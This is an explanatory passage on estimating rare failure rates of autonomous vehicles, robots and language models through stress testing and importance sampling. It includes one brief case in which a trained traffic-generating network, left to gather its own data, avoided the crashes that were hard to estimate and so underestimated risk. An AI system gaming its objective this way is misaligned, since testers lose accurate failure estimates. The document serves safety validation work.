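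Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to cause failures. At each time step, this agent chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading. In the version that Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used on a truck, its reward is

- 0 when the episode ends in a collision
- −α − c × d_min when the episode ends without one
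- log p(a) at every other step

Here p(a) is the assumed probability density of disturbance a, and d_min is the shortest distance between the truck and another vehicle during the episode. The log p(a) terms add up to the log-probability of the whole series of disturbances, so the agent should learn to cause likely collisions rather than unlikely ones. The distance term guides the agent before it has caused any collision, because a near miss receives a smaller penalty than a wide miss. In the truck study, α was 5,000 and c was 1,000. If the distance is in metres, an episode without a collision and with a closest approach of 2 metres ends with a penalty of 7,000.

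The tester must be able to insert disturbances, assign probabilities to them, and observe collisions and distances. The system's internal workings can remain hidden.

Diffusion-based failure sampling, introduced by Delecki and colleagues, needs the same access. It tries to produce many failures in proportion to their natural probabilities, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. The method uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps.

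The program first draws series of disturbances at their natural frequency, simulates each one, and records how close the system came to failure. It then trains the diffusion model to generate disturbances that bring the system to a specified distance from failure, and has the model generate new samples for smaller distances. After simulating these samples, it sets a stricter threshold, such as one that only the most dangerous 30% meet, and retrains the model on all the samples that meet it. It repeats the generation, simulation and retraining until the threshold reaches failure.

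Diffusion sampling can find a wider range of failures than adaptive stress testing. In Delecki and colleagues' simulation of an automatic system that stops F-16 aircraft from hitting the ground, diffusion sampling covered 98% of known failures, while adaptive stress testing covered 0.2%.

### The commercial truck study

In July 2026, Warner and colleagues reported the first use of both methods on a commercial self-driving planner, an autonomous trucking system from Torc Robotics. The company supported the research, and some of its employees were co-authors. The planner generates possible paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules, and optimises it for safety and comfort. It was not trained by reinforcement learning, but the search methods treat the planner as a black box, so they work the same way.

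In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At every step, the program adds an error to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Under ordinary random errors, the truck collided in 40.1% of simulations when controlled by a simple car-following formula, used for comparison, and in none of 2,000 when controlled by the commercial planner. Warner and colleagues then trained each search method for 1,000 episodes and evaluated it on 300 more.

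| Method | Evaluation episodes | Collision rate | Mean log-probability of the errors up to the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | 2,000 | 0% | No collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Both methods found collisions that ordinary testing had missed, but the searches took more than 300 episodes. Adaptive stress testing used 1,000 episodes for training, plus 300 for each of about 15 configurations tried during tuning. Changing only the learning rate moved the collision rate during tuning between 3% and 96%, so an unlucky choice of settings could have made the method look ineffective.

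The stress-testing collisions resembled one another because the reward does not encourage variety. Once the second agent has learned errors that reliably cause a collision, it risks a penalty of at least 5,000 if it tries something different. Warner and colleagues found a consistent pattern in the sideways errors and more variation in the errors along the road. They grouped the failures into three types and reconstructed a typical series of errors for each. These series caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The trained agent also caused a collision in all 200 episodes with the cut-in point moved 5 metres closer or further away.

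The same penalty helps explain why the collisions were less probable. A likely collision earns more reward than an unlikely one, but almost any collision may earn more than none. In the tuning stage, reducing α from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered the collision rate from 96% to 72% and made the errors much more probable. The agent also learned to add unnecessary errors to the right before adding the errors to the left that were needed to cause a collision.

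The collisions found by diffusion sampling had a higher average log-probability than those found by adaptive stress testing, so on average they would have scored higher under adaptive stress testing's reward. Adaptive stress testing had therefore not found the most likely failure, even though its reward was designed for that purpose. Diffusion sampling starts with errors at their natural frequency and gradually keeps the more dangerous ones, which helps it stay closer to likely errors.

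Diffusion sampling produced nine collisions and ten near misses in its 300 episodes. Warner and colleagues classified a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², the truck's maximum. For example, a truck closing at 10 metres per second with 7 metres left would need to brake at about 7.1 m/s². Four of the nine collisions were unavoidable by this definition, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

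Despite this classification, the planner may still be partly at fault for the four collisions. On average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. By then the truck could not stop in time, but it might have avoided the collision by braking earlier.

The results also depend on assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues did not measure a real sensor but assumed random errors centred on zero, with a standard deviation that grows with distance. Along the road, the standard deviation in metres is 0.02 times the distance plus 1, which is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They treat these errors as the largest that a safety specification would allow, so a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe.

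The 94.6% and 3.1% rates apply to errors that a search method selected, in one type of manoeuvre and under an assumed limit on sensor quality, so neither estimates how often the truck would crash on a road. Even the 2,000 ordinary runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below 0.15%, with 95% confidence, for that manoeuvre and those assumed errors.

The assumed model may also give some realistic errors far too low a probability. It treats the error at each step as independent, so the chance of 20 consecutive errors of more than one standard deviation to the left is about 1 in 10¹⁶, but a slightly misaligned sensor could produce such a series all the time. A safety specification that limits only the size of random errors would not rule this out.

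### What a search can prove

A single failure proves that an agent can fail if the tester can reproduce it and a better policy could have avoided it. If the failure occurred in a simulator, the tester also has to check that it could happen in reality.

A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret than one that finds some. Lin and colleagues' Mountain Car agent failed in 56 of 100,000 random tests. Random testing needed about 2,200 tests on average to find a failure, while the fuzzer G-Model needed more than 96,000. A tester who stopped G-Model after 10,000 tests would probably have found no failures and might have concluded that the agent was safe.

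If an agent passed the same number of tests with situations occurring at their natural frequency, testers could at least put an upper limit on its failure rate. A guided search doesn't provide this limit by itself, because it changes how often each situation occurs. Testers need to correct for this change before calculating a failure rate, as Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind did when they used a learned failure predictor to choose their tests.

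When a search finds no failures, testers can make the result more informative by reporting which situations the search reached and how close the agent came to failing. They can also run the same search on an agent with a known weakness to check whether the search finds that weakness. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of failure the search could reach. For example, KataGo's retrained network looked safe against the original ring attacker until that attacker was trained further.

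## How do results from deliberately hard tests become a failure rate?

Testers can turn results from deliberately hard tests into a failure rate by weighting each failure to correct for how much more or less often its situation came up in the tests than it would in normal use. This method, called importance sampling, can reduce the number of tests needed by a factor of hundreds or thousands. But if the tests leave out a situation in which the agent fails, the estimated failure rate can look precise and be far too low.

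Let p(x) be the probability that situation x occurs in deployment, and f(x) the probability that the agent fails in it. The failure rate is

P = Σₓ p(x) f(x)

Now suppose the tester draws situations from a proposal distribution q(x), which makes hard situations more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σₓ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. The tester runs n tests drawn from q, adds up the weights of the tests that failed, and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the procedure it would average out to the true failure rate. The only condition is that q(x) is above zero for every situation x that can occur and in which the agent can fail.

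Suppose someone steps out in front of the delivery robot in 0.1% of episodes, the robot hits them in 2% of those episodes, and it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000 episodes. A tester who runs 10,000 ordinary episodes has an 82% chance of seeing no failures.

If the tester instead makes someone step out in half of the 10,000 tests, the robot fails in about 100 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

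100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 5 million episodes for the same precision.

The calculation depends on the 0.1% figure. If people step out in 0.2% of episodes, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and running more tests won't correct the error if the weight stays at 0.1%.

It also depends on the 5,000 tests in which nobody stepped out. The robot passed them all, so they added nothing to the estimate, but each had a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. A single failure would have raised the estimate from 0.00002 to 0.00022. On their own, 5,000 passes show only that the robot fails in less than 0.06% of ordinary episodes, which is 30 times the estimated failure rate. The 10% standard error is therefore meaningful only if the tester has other reasons to believe ordinary episodes are safe.

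### Situations missing from the proposal

Suppose that half of the people who step out come from an office and half from the lift, so each happens in 0.05% of episodes. The robot hits 1% of the people from an office and 3% of those from the lift, so the overall rate is still 0.00002. The tester has thought only of the offices, so someone steps out of an office in half of the 10,000 tests and nobody steps out in the other half.

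The robot now fails about 50 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001, so the estimate is 0.000005, a quarter of the true rate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0000036 to 0.0000064. Running more tests would narrow the interval but keep it centred on the wrong value.

The tester could try to check whether the proposal covers every situation by averaging the weights of all the tests, including those that passed. If it does, the average should be close to 1. Here the expected average is 0.9995, because the missing situation has a natural probability of 0.0005. But with 10,000 tests, chance alone moves the average by about 0.01, so the tester could not notice a shortfall of 0.0005.

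Giving the lift a tiny probability makes the estimate unbiased again, but not useful. If the tester draws that situation once in a million tests, its weight is 500. More than 99.9% of 10,000-test runs contain no such failure, and their estimate is still about 0.000005. In the remaining runs, a single failure raises the estimate to about 0.05, 2,500 times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the many underestimates on average, but a tester who does only one run will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

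### DeepMind's failure predictor

A tester often has no list of hazards to choose from. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind instead used records of the agent's own training, so collecting the data required no extra episodes. An agent fails much more often early in training, so these records contain many failures even if the finished agent almost never fails. The researchers trained a neural network on the records to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration.

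They tested the method on two simulated tasks with agents trained by reinforcement learning. One agent drove a car in a racing simulator. The starting situation was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The other agent controlled a humanoid that started in a given standing pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The humanoid agent had also learned from 1,000 recorded runs of another agent.

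To search for a failure, the program drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at their natural frequency and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted failure probability. If the agent passed, the program drew a new set.

Estimating the failure rate requires a proposal that covers all the failures, including those that are harder to provoke. Uesato and colleagues proved that the best proposal is

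q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x)

If two tracks are equally common and the agent crashes on them 1% and 4% of the time, the tester should draw the more dangerous track twice as often, not four times as often. This is because the variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)² f(x)/q(x), which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f(x). If each situation always led to a failure or always to a pass, f(x) would be 1 or 0, so the square root would change nothing and the best proposal would contain only the failing situations.

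The true failure probability f(x) is unknown, so the program uses the predictor's output instead. It draws situations at their natural frequency and keeps each with probability √f(x). On average, it keeps half of the situations with a predicted failure probability of 25% and 1 in 100 of those with a predicted probability of 1 in 10,000. It runs the agent only on the situations it keeps and gives each a weight of Z/√f(x), where Z is the average of √f(x) over situations drawn at their natural frequency.

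Doubling every predicted probability would not change the proposal or the weights, because the common factor cancels. The predictor can therefore overestimate the overall danger, as one trained on weaker agents tends to do, as long as it gets the relative danger of different situations right.

The search figures in the table are medians over five agents. The rate figures are the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true rate.

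| Task | First failure, ordinary testing | First failure, with predictor | Failure rate, ordinary testing | Failure rate, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the median effort of finding a failure by a factor of 198 in driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it reduced the effort of estimating the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. The reduction was smaller for the rate because less obvious failures also contribute to it, while a search can stop at the most obvious one.

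Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting situations that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this search took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. One agent passed in all the situations where it had previously failed but still failed in others, so the search had to return to ordinary testing. Passing a collection of past failures may mean only that the agent has learned those cases.

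They also used the method to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 ordinary episodes in total, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so ordinary testing could not rank those 36. Testing with the predictor quickly identified the weaker versions, and the version selected this way was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing. The failure rate rose and fell during training, so the last version was not the safest. Average return usually rises fairly steadily over training, so a developer who watched only the return would have had no reason to prefer an earlier version.

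This assumes that weak and strong versions of the agent fail in related ways. Suppose the early versions of the delivery robot move too slowly to slip on a wet floor, but the finished robot moves fast enough to slip. The training records would contain no such failures, so the predictor may treat wet floors as safe. The program would then rarely test them, and the estimate would usually be too low, as in the example of the lift.

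Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk for the humanoid by using a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running ordinary tests alongside the guided ones and using the ordinary estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps only with failures common enough for ordinary tests to find.

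Their own results were probably not much affected, because they checked the estimates against 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. A developer testing a real robot could not make the same check.

### Training traffic to test a car

DeepMind's method chooses only the starting situation, but danger on a road also depends on what other drivers do during the journey. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by using reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic that tests the car. The car itself can use any kind of driving software.

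In their simulated traffic, every vehicle chooses one of 33 actions (a left or right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations) every tenth of a second. The importance weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all these choices. A drive with 100 choices has a weight of about 0.00003 if each choice has a weight of 0.9, and about 14,000 if each has a weight of 1.1. An estimate built from such different weights would be extremely unstable.

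Feng and colleagues keep the weights under control by changing the traffic very little. Most of the time, every vehicle follows the natural traffic model. At a critical moment, they use a formula to identify the most dangerous vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and the neural network sets only the probability of that manoeuvre. For example, if the network raises the probability that a driver cuts in from its natural value of 0.0001 to 0.1, the weight of the drive falls by a factor of 1,000 if the driver cuts in and rises by about 11% otherwise.

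To train this network, Feng and colleagues remove uncritical states from the training data, using the filtering that Liu and Feng had analysed in their work on the curse of rarity. They define a state mathematically as uncritical if nothing the surrounding vehicles do there would change the expected outcome, such as the probability that the car will crash. In practice, they identify these states using an approximate upper limit on the car's chance of crashing within about a second. The simulated drive still passes through these states, but training skips them and links each critical state directly to the next.

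In a preliminary experiment, the traffic was trained simply to cause as many crashes as possible. The filter removed 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. The traffic learned to cause crashes with the filter, but training made no progress without it.

For their main experiments, Feng and colleagues chose a reward that reduces the variance of the crash-rate estimate. A drive without a crash scores zero. A drive with a crash gets a penalty, which grows as the crash becomes less likely under the network relative to natural traffic. To reduce the penalty, the network has to make every kind of crash in the data reasonably likely. Rewarding the traffic for causing as many crashes as possible would give a worse estimate, because the traffic could learn one reliable manoeuvre and neglect the others.

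The network must not collect this data itself, because it could then avoid penalties by never producing the crashes that are hard to estimate. When Feng and colleagues let the network collect the data, it underestimated the car's true crash rate, even though its own crash rate rose during training, which looked like success. They solved the problem by collecting data with a fixed rule that chooses the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments.

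The table shows how many tests it took for the 90% confidence interval to narrow to within 30% of the estimate on either side. The figures for natural traffic on the test tracks are calculated, because measuring them would take more laps than anyone could drive.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
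| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

These counts leave out the simulated driving needed to train the traffic, but developers can reuse the trained traffic to test several cars. Traffic trained against one simulated car gave an accurate estimate for another, about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic did.

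On the short highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 310 tests in the trained traffic and about 1 in 6.3 million in natural traffic, so an average crash in the trained traffic had a weight of about 1/20,000. To check the weighted results, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million drives in natural traffic. At that rate, these drives contained about 37 crashes, which is enough to check the overall crash rate roughly, but not the rate of each type of crash with much precision.

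The track tests used a Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system with separate modules for planning and control. The car drove on real roads at two test sites in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the car by radio. The tests therefore covered the car's planning and physical response, but not its ability to detect other vehicles with its own sensors.

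The large reductions on the tracks are also not directly comparable with those in simulation. Feng and colleagues expected their detailed traffic model to require around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so they switched to a simpler one. The crash rates from the track describe how the car would do in that simplified traffic. With only 156 or 117 tests, these rates also depend heavily on the trained traffic having learned all the important ways to cause a crash.

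Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because its estimates have the same expected value as estimates from natural traffic in the simulator. They can still be biased as estimates of the crash rate on real roads. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, both methods will be wrong by the same amount on average, a problem that a later section examines.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

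Another approach divides a rare failure into a series of likelier stages. To crash into the vehicle ahead, a car must first come within 50 metres of it, then within 20, then within 10, and so on. If each stage can happen only after the one before, the probability of a crash is the product of the stage probabilities:

P(crash) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 after stage 1) × … × P(crash after the last stage)

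In multilevel splitting, the tester runs the simulator with events at their natural frequency and saves the state of every run that reaches the first stage. New runs start from copies of these states, with new random events, and the tester saves those that reach the next stage. Suppose a crash has a probability of one in a million, divided into six stages, each with a 10% chance of being reached from the one before. With 1,000 runs per stage, or 6,000 in all, the relative error is about √(6 × 9/1,000) = 23%. Ordinary testing would need about 18 million runs to match that error.

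In practice, the error is usually larger because many later runs descend from the same few saved states and resemble one another. The tester also needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, and a measure of how close a run has come to failure. Uesato and colleagues did not use staged methods because they recorded only whether the agent failed, which gives no intermediate stages.

The choice of measure can also hide failures. If the stages depend on the distance to the vehicle ahead, the tester will concentrate on runs in which that distance is short. A car that stays far behind the vehicle ahead but hits one beside it may never reach the second stage.

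Testers can also use stages to find a proposal for importance sampling. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues did this with the cross-entropy method in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). Like diffusion-based failure sampling, their program works towards failure through increasingly strict thresholds, here on the shortest time to collision. At each threshold, it adjusts the proposal to make drives like the most dangerous few per cent more common. When the threshold reaches the level that defines a dangerous event, the program draws new drives from the best proposal and weights them in the usual way.

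O'Kelly and colleagues used the method to test a driving policy based on a deep neural network on a simulated highway. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary testing. It needs no access to the policy's internal workings, so it applies equally to policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The proposal's shape matters as well as its centre. Many methods use bell-shaped proposals, whose probabilities fall very quickly away from the centre. Gao and Karniadakis (2025) explain in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* that these light-tailed proposals make the search slow and unstable when failures are extremely rare, especially if the failures lie in several separate regions. A proposal centred on one region may give another so little probability that any failure found there has an enormous weight.

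Gao and Karniadakis therefore mix in a heavy-tailed distribution, which still draws some situations far from the centre, and reduce its share as the search proceeds. Their method was more accurate and stable than the standard one on engineering reliability problems, but they did not test it on learned agents. It also cannot help with situations that are missing from the simulator.

### Guarantees for a limited number of tests

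An unbiased estimate can still be far too low in any one set of tests, so a tester may want an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a stated confidence. The usual formulas for pass and fail counts do not apply, because the failures have different weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive a limit for weighted failures in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*.

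They first put a cap on the weights. The tester draws a fraction α of the tests from a distribution s(x), which concentrates on suspected failures, and the rest at their natural frequency:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if α is one half. Statisticians call this proposal a defensive mixture. It covers every possible situation, because the natural draws can include even those the tester has never thought of.

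With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is then at most

estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

Here V is the sample variance of the weighted results, with a pass counted as zero. A good proposal shrinks the middle term by making V small, but the last term does not depend on how good the proposal is.

For the delivery robot, this gives a higher upper limit than ordinary testing usually would. Suppose the tester makes someone step out in half of the 10,000 tests, as before, and draws the other half at their natural frequency. The estimate is still about 0.00002, and at 95% confidence the middle term adds only 0.000005. But the last term adds 0.0017, so the upper limit is about 0.17%. That is nearly six times the 0.03% limit from 10,000 ordinary tests without a failure, and ordinary testing has an 82% chance of producing no failures.

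A tighter formula could lower this limit only so far, because the guarantee has to cover failures the tester did not anticipate, and only the natural draws provide evidence about those. Even if all 5,000 natural draws pass, an unanticipated kind of failure could still occur in 0.06% of episodes. Importance sampling can measure known hazards efficiently, but it needs as many natural draws as ordinary testing to rule out unknown ones. To claim a lower limit, the tester has to show by other means that the robot is safe outside the known hazards.

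The formula works better when failures are common enough for ordinary testing to find many of them. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a simulated cruise-control system with a failure rate of about 0.85%. As the number of tests, n, grew, the gap between the limit and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary testing.

The benefit was much smaller for a simulated four-rotor drone with a failure rate of about 1.37%. A million weighted tests gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for a million ordinary tests. The program had missed some of the regions where the drone failed, but the natural draws still covered them. Both systems used conventional controllers, but the guarantee depends only on how the tester draws and weights the situations.

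### Rare outputs of language models

Importance sampling also applies to language-model agents, including those trained by reinforcement learning, because such an agent chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from probabilities that the tester can read. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses as its proposal a copy of the model trained to make a chosen rare output more common while staying close to the original. The importance weight is the product, over all tokens, of each token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The same product works for agents that use tools, because the tools' responses have the same probabilities in both cases and cancel out. For 50-token outputs from the small model GPT-2, estimating events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million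 took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling, with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Including the computation needed to train the copy, the saving was still more than 800-fold. These events were appearances of a particular token, which are easy to verify, rather than harmful actions by an agent. The method also needs a signal to guide the copy's training towards the event, and if that signal doesn't cover some of the ways the event can happen, the weights of the observed samples may look stable while the estimate is too low. Each estimate applies to one prompt, so calculating a rate for deployment also requires knowing how often users give each prompt.

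### Weighting by severity

Importance weights correct for how often each situation occurs but not for how bad a failure is, so a scratched wall and a broken leg count equally if their situations have the same weight. To estimate expected harm, the tester multiplies each failure's importance weight by a severity score h(x), adds up the results and divides by the number of tests. The severity score is a judgement about how much the harm matters, unlike the importance weight, which is a fact about deployment.

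Suppose a tester compares two delivery robots in 10,000 tests each. In half of the tests, a box blocks the corridor, and a failure means a dented box. This situation occurs in 0.1% of episodes in use, so each failure has a weight of 0.002. In the other half, a person is standing on the stairs below the robot, and a failure means a serious injury. This situation occurs in 0.005% of episodes in use, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001. The tester judges an injury to be 100 times as bad as a dented box and assumes that neither robot fails in other situations.

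| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Better robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dented boxes in 5,000 tests | 100 | 40 | B |
| Injuries in 5,000 tests | 50 | 200 | A |
| Total failures in the tests | 150 | 240 | A |
| Failures per million episodes in use | 20.5 | 10 | B |
| Harm per million episodes, in dented boxes | 70 | 208 | A |

Robot A has fewer failures in the tests, but only because the tests make people on the stairs as common as boxes in the corridor. Weighting the failures by probability puts robot B first, with about half robot A's failure rate. Weighting them by severity as well puts robot A back in first place, with about a third as much harm as robot B. Robot B would rank first only if an injury counted for less than 8 dented boxes, so the tester can tell that robot A is the better choice without an exact severity score for an injury.

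The best proposal also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. For expected harm, the best proposal is proportional to p(x) h(x) √f(x) if the severity in each situation is fixed. For robot A, the tester should run about 3% of the tests on the stairs to estimate the failure rate, but about 78% to estimate the harm. A set of tests designed to measure the failure rate precisely may therefore contain very few of the most harmful failures.

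Severity also determines how low a failure rate the tests must be able to measure. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a company judges that one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so its tests must be able to detect a rate of one accident per 100 million miles.

Testers can also report severity without reducing it to a single score. Feng and colleagues recorded the speed difference between the vehicles at each crash and used the importance weights to estimate how often crashes at each speed difference would occur in natural traffic. Readers can then apply their own severity scores to these results.

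## Why is it hard to test physical robots in rare situations?

Physical robots are hard to test in rare situations because testers cannot put a robot directly into most of these situations, each attempt takes time and supervision, and a failure may break the robot or injure someone. Testers can do some of the testing with simulators, learned video models or records of earlier runs instead. So far, researchers have checked these substitutes mainly against average success rates, so it is unclear how well they reproduce rare failures.

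### Obstacles on real hardware

A program can set a simulator to any state, such as a walking robot halfway through a fall or a cup slipping through a gripper. A tester can't do this with a real robot. The slip depends on the speed of the cup, the pressure of the fingers and the friction between them at the same instant, and the robot has to reach that combination by moving. Methods that save a dangerous state and restart from it, such as multilevel splitting, therefore don't work directly on hardware. The tester can usually choose only the starting arrangement, and perhaps push the robot once it is moving.

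Physical tests also occupy the robot and need resets and supervision, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *WorldFailBench*. If a trial and its reset take two minutes, 50 trials take less than two hours. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials requires 30,000 trials without a failure. These would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

A failure can change the robot being tested. For example, a legged robot may bend a joint when it falls. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026; not the group behind CureFuzz) limited the disturbances in their robot-arm experiments and worked away from people. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude the strongest disturbances and every situation that involves a person.

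Conditions also change between trials. Finger pads wear smooth, daylight moves across the table, and a knocked camera loses its calibration. Small changes can greatly affect the success rate when a policy is near the limit of its abilities. In simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues found cases in which moving a cup by 4 centimetres or turning a tray by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero. These cases are not typical, because they were searching for such large effects. But a tester who runs one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon could mistake the effect of changed conditions for a difference between the policies. Alternating the two policies reduces this risk.

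The tester may also fail to observe the state that mattered. A video shows that a cup fell, but not whether the finger pads were damp. In one set of simulated tasks, He and colleagues gave their failure predictor 437 numbers describing the objects in the scene. On a real arm, they had only eight image coordinates locating a banana and a plate. These coordinates don't indicate how slippery the banana is. The program also finds both objects by colour, so a change in lighting could alter the coordinates.

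### Choosing scenarios by predicted risk

He and colleagues tried to make better use of a limited number of runs by predicting which situations were dangerous. They trained a "criticality model", a small neural network that scores each situation by how likely the policy is to fail in it. The scores rank situations but are not accurate probabilities. The researchers used the scores to choose training scenarios and tests, and to decide which of two policies should control the robot.

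He and colleagues tested a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the program could put a bump or a hollow near the robot, chosen from 10,000 combinations of position, radius and height. Falls, hard knocks, getting stuck and running out of time all counted as failures. The original policy failed in about 0.036% of runs, or one in 2,800, so it would take about 280,000 ordinary test runs to observe 100 failures. They made high-scoring terrain more common and used importance weights to correct the results. With about 120,000 weighted runs per version, the estimated failure rate fell from 0.0358% to 0.0147% after six rounds of training. A little under half of that reduction came from changing the risk score at which the newly trained policy takes over from the original, without any further training. They did not repeat the test on a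 real quadruped.

On the real arm, the program could choose only where the banana and the plate were at the start. The robot had to put the banana on the plate. Its policy, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and it had learned from human demonstrations. The weighting works the same way for a policy trained by reward. The program generated 10,000 starting arrangements, scored each one, and drew arrangements with probability

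q = 0.1 × (1/10,000) + 0.9 × (the arrangement's share of the total score)

An arrangement with three times the average score is 2.8 times as likely to be sampled as under equal weighting, while one with a tenth of the average score is 0.19 times as likely. The researchers collected 100 new demonstrations this way and used them to train a "specialist" policy. They then drew 50 test scenes from a mixture of the same form and ran each policy once in every scene.

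| Policy | Estimated failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.15% | 6.22–16.72% |
| Further training on randomly chosen arrangements | 18.05% | 9.43–28.25% |
| Original, replaced by the randomly trained policy in risky scenes | 8.53% | 4.59–13.12% |
| Specialist | 6.05% | 1.83–11.93% |
| Original, replaced by the specialist in risky scenes | 3.72% | 1.31–6.63% |

The intervals are wide but may still be too narrow, because they come from repeatedly resampling the 50 recorded trials and so cannot account for a failure that might have happened in a heavily weighted scene but didn't. He et al. report an effective sample size of 12.4, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, so the largest weight was at least four times the average. If the average was near its expected value of 1, a single failure in that scene would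 add about 8 percentage points or more to an estimate.

The benefit of switching between the original and the specialist is particularly uncertain. Switching lowered the estimate by 2.33 points compared with the specialist alone, with an interval from 0 to 6.99. The upper end is three times 2.33, which is what resampling would produce if the whole difference came from one trial. The robot also never ran the combined policy in these tests. To calculate its result, the researchers used the recorded outcome, for each scene, of whichever policy the score would have selected.

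Running the three policies in each of the 50 scenes took 150 runs, and choosing the switching threshold took another 200. All these runs were for a policy that originally failed in about one run in nine. The arm's criticality model learned from 99 labelled runs. If the arm had failed as rarely as the simulated quadruped, there would have been a 96% chance that those runs contained no failures for the model to learn from.

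### Critical and ordinary coverage

A fixed budget also forces a choice between dangerous and ordinary situations. A study by He and colleagues illustrated this with a small classification problem instead of a robot. It compared two training sets, each with 10 critical and 100 ordinary examples per batch. The first set drew its critical examples from one region and its ordinary examples from ten, and the second did the reverse. Compared with the first set, training on the second raised accuracy on the nine critical regions missing from the first from 45% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary examples from 92% to 71%.

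The robot results show a similar pattern, although He and colleagues did not measure its cause. In two collections of simulated tasks, the specialist acting alone failed more often than the original policy (2.13% against 1.87% in one, and 16.3% against 14.4% in the other). Weighting cannot fix this, because it changes how much each collected scene counts but adds no new scenes. Testers also have to choose which arrangements to try. A tester who uses all 50 trials on the riskiest ones will learn little about the others, where the robot may spend most of its working life.

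### What simulators and video models can replace

A simulator avoids most of the physical difficulties of testing a robot. It can start in any state it can represent, run thousands of trials without damage, and record every variable. But someone has to model each object, and soft materials, liquids and contact between surfaces are hard to simulate accurately.

With a learned video model, also called a world model, researchers don't have to build each scene by hand. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements, and generates the next images. The policy responds to these images as if they were real, and the process repeats.

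Researchers usually compare predicted and real success rates with two numbers. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the predicted rates, plotted against the real ones, lie on a rising straight line. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures errors in ranking. Each policy is compared with the policies that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and MMRV is the average, over all policies, of the largest real difference in success rate. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and a model predicts 40%, 20% and 25%. The last two are in the wrong order and really differ by 10 points, so MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.067. The correlation is 0.84, even though every prediction is at least 25 points too low.

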